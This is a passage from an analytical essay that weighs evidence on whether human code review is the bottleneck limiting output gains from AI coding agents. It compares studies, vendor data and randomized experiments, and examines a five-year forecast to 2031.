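Chen and Stratton write, in a passage quoted by Pipeline Mag, that if the effect comes through the "quality channel", relief "would require improvements in the technology itself". Pipeline Mag takes this to mean that adding reviewers may not address the problem. That is too strong for a simple queue, where an additional reviewer can do a repeat review as easily as a first one. It makes more sense if new reviewers have to come from the firm's own engineers. An engineer who moves to review stops writing code, and if the firm has already divided its people sensibly between the two, moving more of them won't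 increase what it finishes. Better drafts save time for both the reviewer and the author.

But drafts can improve without better agents. Woodruff advises engineers to generate half as much code, limit the size of each change and review what the agent wrote before asking anyone else to. The last suggestion seems clearly right, since the engineer submitting the change can catch an obvious mistake with the least effort.

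Halving the code is harder to defend. For the busy reviewers in the example, 10% fewer pull requests would bring the eventual average down from 31 working days to a little over four, but the firm would also merge 10% fewer changes. If it cut submissions in half, it would merge fewer changes than it did before it had agents. So the advice works best for code that wasn't worth much, or that could do the same job in half as many lines. The software developer Ronacher describes a milder version, in which a project limits the inflow of code until people can handle it.

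Hiring helps less than the queue formula implies if reviewers must know the code, as most at these firms do. Suppose the team with a capacity of 10 consists of two people who can each do five reviews a week. If either can review anything and 7.23 pull requests arrive each week, a pull request spends an average of 1.8 working days in review. If each person knows only half of the code and gets half of the pull requests, the average doubles to 3.6 days, with the same team size and workload. A new employee who learns one half of the code doesn't shorten the queue for the other half.

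Firms may also be training fewer future reviewers. A team that stops hiring juniors in 2026 will have fewer people who know its code in 2031. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The interviews cover businesses across the economy, so they may not describe software teams well.

### The simulation to 2031

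Woodruff reports that the November version ends with a five-year simulation of two cases. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031, an average of roughly 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, to about 4.4 times today's level, an average of roughly 35% a year.

Output levels off because the steps are complementary. As agents get better, coding takes less of a firm's time, until speeding it up further saves almost nothing. "Present pace" probably means that the time a given review takes stays the same, since output would keep growing if review kept getting faster.

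Woodruff doesn't give the simulation's assumptions, such as how fast coding improves each year, whether drafts get better and how many engineers firms employ. Estimates of how labour is divided allow a rough check. With the same staff and only coding getting faster, coding would have to make up about 37% of the work now and shrink to almost nothing for output to level off at 57.8% above today's. That share is just above the 25–35% that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* gives for writing and testing code, so the slow-review figure of 57.8% looks plausible as a ceiling.

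The fast-review figure of 341.4% is much harder to reach. Coding and review together would have to make up at least 77% of the work, and both would have to shrink to almost no time. If coding is 35% at most, review would have to be 42% or more, with less than a quarter left for debugging, meetings, documentation and deciding what to build. Those steps would probably become the new bottleneck well before output quadrupled, unless AI sped them up too. The figure is best read as the gain if only coding and review ever limited output.

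Both figures are also given to a decimal place, which is too precise for a five-year projection that starts from a borderline estimate of finished work.

### What could break the forecast

Better drafts could push output above 57.8% even if people never review faster, because each change would need fewer repeat reviews. The data in the November version stop in August 2026, and agents have kept improving since. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect AI to address the human bottlenecks as it improves. But if engineers give agents larger and stranger tasks as the agents improve, the drafts might be no easier to review than today's.

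AI approval would remove some changes from the human queue. Ronacher doubts that this solves the problem. In his view, the machine that writes the code should review it at the same time, so anything that reaches a person has already passed the most critical review a machine can give. The person's remaining role is to be accountable for the code. If firms still believe that a machine can't be accountable, somebody has to understand the code, and how fast people can understand it still limits output, however good the machine's review was. On this argument, the difference between the two cases depends less on how capable the models become than on whom firms and their customers are willing to hold responsible.

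Some firms have already settled that question by changing their rules. *The Velocity Paradox* describes a company that, according to its founder, does no code review and relies on the automated tests that run on every change. Another company gives agents full control of the machines that serve its customers. *The Velocity Paradox* contrasts these companies, which developed alongside coding agents, with firms that have old systems to maintain. Old systems often have gaps in their tests that only long-serving staff know about, so relying on tests without code review would be riskier there.

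Reorganizing may still matter more than any single tool. At the companies Anthropic interviewed, the most valuable uses of AI often involved changing roles and workplaces around it. This is weak evidence about the average firm, because Anthropic sells the AI these companies use and the sample didn't include companies that had given up on AI. But it suggests that a forecast based on how firms divide work today could be out of date well before 2031.

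If many firms tighten their rules by requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, review will become slower than it is now, and output could fall short of even the 57.8%.

The forecast could also change how firms behave. Woodruff expects people to cite the gap between the two figures in board presentations when they ask why review is so slow, and worries that managers will respond by pushing approvals through.

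## What other datasets and experiments show

The closest comparison to the Harvard study is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, in which the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. With the full range of AI tools, they made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. A release is a packaged version of the software with a version number and a list of changes. These figures are from the paper's May 27, 2026 version, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gave the same figures in September.

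### Developers on GitHub

The economists first had to find out when each developer adopted a tool. For GitHub Copilot, they used Microsoft's internal usage records. For other tools, they looked for traces in public code. For example, Claude Code reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so they dated adoption from the developer's first change to such a file.

They then matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active one year earlier. If a developer started using Claude Code in June 2025, her match would be someone who opened a pull request in June 2024 and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 12 weeks. The economists went back a year because by 2025 many developers who left no trace of AI use in public code were probably using it privately.

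The main estimates are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because developers experiment a lot with a new tool at first. The table gives them for three kinds of AI coding tool: autocomplete; interactive agents, which work under a developer's supervision; and autonomous agents, which carry out a whole task alone.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
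| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – |

The headline figures are roughly the sums of these rows. The 180% for commits is 36 plus 109 plus 34, but these estimates come from partly different groups of developers, so the economists didn't observe any one group whose commits rose by 180%. The 30% for releases is the sum of only two estimates, since the economists give no separate one for autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. Without those agents, the rise in commits would be about 145%, so comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap between commits and releases.

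The word "projects" is also misleading. The measure counts the code repositories a developer contributed to, whether or not she finished anything in them. A developer who does twice as much work on the same application still has one project, so part of the fall from 180% to 50% comes from the choice of measure. Releases are closer to finished software, but a team that releases a new version monthly may keep doing so even if each version contains twice as many improvements.

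The results for individual tools differed widely from the average. Claude Code users made 199% more commits and published 29% more releases. Users of OpenAI's Codex made 94% more commits, not counting those the agent made in its own pull requests. Their releases rose by 0.2%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The economists can't tell whether the tools differ this much or Claude Code attracted more sophisticated programmers.

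### Why the gains look so much larger than Harvard's

The rise in commits was only 20% in the August version of the Harvard paper, partly because that figure covers whole firms and not just users. Another reason is that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* averages each developer's percentage change, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as someone who codes all day. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average change is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits.

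Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of the sample and by 62% in the most active quarter, whose members averaged about 21 commits a week. Engineers at Jellyfish's customers are probably more like the most active quarter. If half the engineers at a firm used agents and each made 62% more commits, the firm's total would rise by 31%, which is not far from 20%.

The two studies also cover different software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses public repositories, so it misses most of the internal company software that makes up the Harvard sample. It also includes only adopters who had started using their tools by the end of 2025, whereas the November version of the Harvard paper has data to August 2026. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025, so the gains from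 current agents may well be larger than either study's averages.

### Where the gain shrinks

Chen and Stratton have records of how long each review took. Demirer, Musolff and Yang don't measure review time, but infer that people are the bottleneck because the gains get smaller at each stage. Review is one of several stages where people could be the bottleneck.

With autocomplete, lines of code rose 228%, pull requests 11% and releases 10%. Almost all of the drop between code written and releases came before review, so slow reviewers can't explain most of it. Interactive agents fit the review explanation better, since pull requests rose 65% and releases only 20%. But an even larger part of the gain disappeared before developers opened the pull requests.

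Some of that earlier loss probably isn't real, because verbose code inflates line counts. Measured from pull requests, 31% of the gain from interactive agents remains at release (20 divided by 65), compared with 38% at resolved issues in the November version of the Harvard paper. The two studies' estimates of how much more code AI produces differ widely, but their estimates of how much of the gain remains after a developer asks for review are fairly close.

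The economists also fitted a model to the autocomplete results, which gave their 0.25 estimate of how easily AI and human effort can replace each other. Under the fitted model, even an unlimited increase at one stage could raise output at the next by no more than 59%. Yet interactive agents raised the number of files that developers changed by 187%. The economists explain this by saying that agents also help directly with the later stages, so the limit that held for autocomplete no longer applies. That is reasonable, but it makes the 0.25 estimate a poor guide to how agents will affect software production. The economists themselves call the model highly stylized and the estimate suggestive.

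Many of the developers may also work alone, with no colleagues to review their code. Before adopting agents, developers in the sample averaged nearly six commits a week on public repositories but only about 0.6 pull requests, and a solo developer can add code straight to the main codebase without a pull request. If gains shrink for solo developers too, the cause must be something other than review, such as testing, deciding what to build or losing interest in a half-finished project. The published averages don't separate solo developers from teams, so it's hard to tell how much this matters.

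App stores offer a rough check on whether code review is the bottleneck, because one person can publish an app without a colleague's approval. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. After a long decline, new apps on Google Play recovered from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. One would expect the App Store's growth if agents help most where nobody has to review the code, but these are simple counts over time, and other things may have contributed.

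Total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were worse or people had no time to discover them, and faster code review would solve neither problem.

Delay could also explain part of the gap, since code written today may ship weeks or months later (Quartz, 2026). The estimated effect on releases builds up gradually after adoption, as one would expect if some of the code had not yet shipped. A delay would also fit the rise in the Harvard estimate for resolved issues between August and November, but the change in the sample could explain that rise equally well.

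### Figures from CircleCI and Faros AI

Companies that sell tools to software teams can publish much newer data. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for its customers. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, reports on more than 22 million of these runs from August 2026. It distinguishes runs on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where engineers prepare changes, from runs on the main branch, which holds the shared codebase.

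The number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen by 40% since the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17% for main-branch workflows. (A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as building the program and running its tests.) So work in preparation grew more than twice as fast as work that reached the main codebase. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day, as in the second quarter, but the busiest 5% went from 9.1 times the median to 10.4 times. Much of the growth on the main branch may therefore come from a small number of very productive teams.

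These figures count automated activity, which can change for reasons that have little to do with finished work. If an engineer has an agent try the same job in three ways and keeps the best result, this could add three feature branches but only one change to the main branch, with nothing stuck in review. CircleCI argues that teams are starting more work than they finish, with reviewing, testing and combining changes all lagging behind. It doesn't report how long review takes, so its figures can't separate review from the other steps. The company also stands to gain from this explanation, since it sells automated testing and recommends it as part of the solution.

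Encouragingly, the share of main-branch runs that succeeded, which was at a five-year low early in 2026, had recovered by August, and teams were also fixing failures sooner. Agents' drafts may have improved over the summer, or reviewers may have been stopping more of the bad ones.

*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports June 2025 results from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The results cover more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. The teams that used AI most merged 98% more pull requests than the others but finished only 21% more tasks, and their reviews took 91% longer.

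These teams merged nearly twice as many pull requests, so slow review hadn't stopped the code from getting through, although people often cite the 91% increase in review time as evidence that review holds back output. Their pull requests were also 154% larger. If the two averages can be multiplied, the teams merged about five times as much code, yet they completed only 21% more tasks. Most of that gap would then have to come from something other than waiting for a merge, possibly bloated code or more pull requests per task than before. The larger pull requests could also explain the longer reviews by themselves, unlike in the Harvard study, where size did not change significantly.

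Neither company's figures include the kind of comparison that Chen and Stratton make. CircleCI's customers in August may not be the same ones it had in the winter. In Faros AI's data, the teams that use AI most may always have been quick teams with new codebases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* tests how misleading such patterns can be by repeating its analysis for Docker, a popular software-packaging tool that contains no AI. Commits jumped by 413% in the first week after developers adopted Docker and were still 23% higher months later. Docker may make developers somewhat more productive, but people also tend to pick up new tools when they are about to do a lot of work, and a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole increase to the tool.

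### Experiments with random assignment

Randomized experiments assign the tool by chance, so keen developers and busy teams can't select themselves into the group that uses it. But most experiments on AI coding measure how long a developer spends on a task and leave out what happens when a colleague has to review the code.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a small web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Only 35 people completed the task, as *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* points out, and the researchers didn't assess the quality of the code. Nobody had to review it or fit it into an existing product, so the result has almost no bearing on the review bottleneck.

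A larger set of experiments took place during ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom was given access to AI code completion. Completed tasks rose 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. These experiments are better evidence about real companies, but they tested a tool that only suggests code as the developer types. They also compared colleagues who may review each other's code, so some of the measured gain could come from delays to the developers without the tool.

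METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on experienced programmers. Between February and June 2025, sixteen open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The result was surprising at the time, but the tools tested are now well over a year old.

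METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. The larger problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

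The missing developers and tasks were the ones people expected AI to help most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Agents also made time harder to measure, because a developer who works on one task while an agent works on another can't easily say how long either took.

Even a perfect version of METR's experiment would be a poor test of the Harvard finding, because it assigns AI task by task. Suppose a developer uses an agent for half of her tasks and sends all her pull requests to the same reviewer. If the agent's pull requests lengthen the reviewer's queue, the ones she wrote by hand wait longer too. The measured difference between the two kinds of task could be zero even though the whole team has slowed down. An experiment has to assign agents to entire teams, with separate reviewers, to measure that effect.

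Such an experiment would also have to vary the number of reviewers. A company could give agents to half of its teams at random, then give additional reviewers to half of the teams with agents and half of those without. Agents should raise finished work far more on the teams with additional reviewers if review is the main limit, and by about the same amount on both if the limit is somewhere else. The 2024 experiment with AI-written patches for review comments randomized part of the review process, but it tested an aid to reviewing, not the effect of having more code to review.

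*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tracks code through to the merge, but without random assignment. At the company with the "2x mandate", a developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. The increase was almost the same for merged pull requests as for all pull requests, so hardly any of the gain was lost in review, despite the heavier load on reviewers. The share of changes that the company later undid also stayed flat.

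### How well the evidence agrees

The table compares an early measure of work with a later one from each source. The ratio is the increase in the later measure divided by the increase in the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 would mean that both increased by the same amount.

| Source | Earlier measure | Later measure | Ratio | Change in review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard study, November version, from Woodruff | Pull requests, +35.7% | Resolved issues, +13.7% | 0.38 | +56.1% to approval |
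| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, interactive agents | Pull requests, +65% | Releases, +20% | 0.31 | Not measured |
| CircleCI, from Confident Commit | Feature-branch workflows, +40% | Main-branch workflows, +17% | 0.43 | Not measured |
| Faros AI | Merged pull requests, +98% | Completed tasks, +21% | 0.21 | +91% |

All four ratios are well below 1. They shouldn't be averaged, because releases and resolved issues are different things. But the sources have different weaknesses, so it's unlikely that one error produced the whole pattern. Someone privately using AI at a late-adopting firm can distort the Harvard comparison, but not a comparison with developers from a year earlier. A change in what counts as a Jira issue wouldn't affect the number of releases on GitHub.

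The sources agree less on whether AI slows review down. Review got much slower in the Harvard study after firms adopted agents, but it got faster in Awan's study with or without them. The results may differ because Awan's study covered public projects, whose maintainers are under no obligation to review anything carefully, while a company's engineers have to get a colleague's change into the product, but this is only a guess. Google's DORA surveys of technology professionals also gave mixed results. More AI use was associated with slightly slower software delivery in the 2024 survey and with faster delivery in 2025.

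The hardest question is whether slow review causes most of the gap. Only Chen and Stratton measure both review time and finished software against a comparison group, and even they don't observe what would have happened if review had kept up. Other causes are possible, including how little of the day developers spend writing code. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer writes code for 52 minutes a day. If that is typical, even instant coding and review would leave most of the working day unchanged.

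Old code may be another bottleneck. At the company with the "2x mandate", the gain was concentrated in the newer repositories, with little in the old ones. Both had the same tools and target, so something about old code seems to have held the developers back before their changes reached a reviewer.
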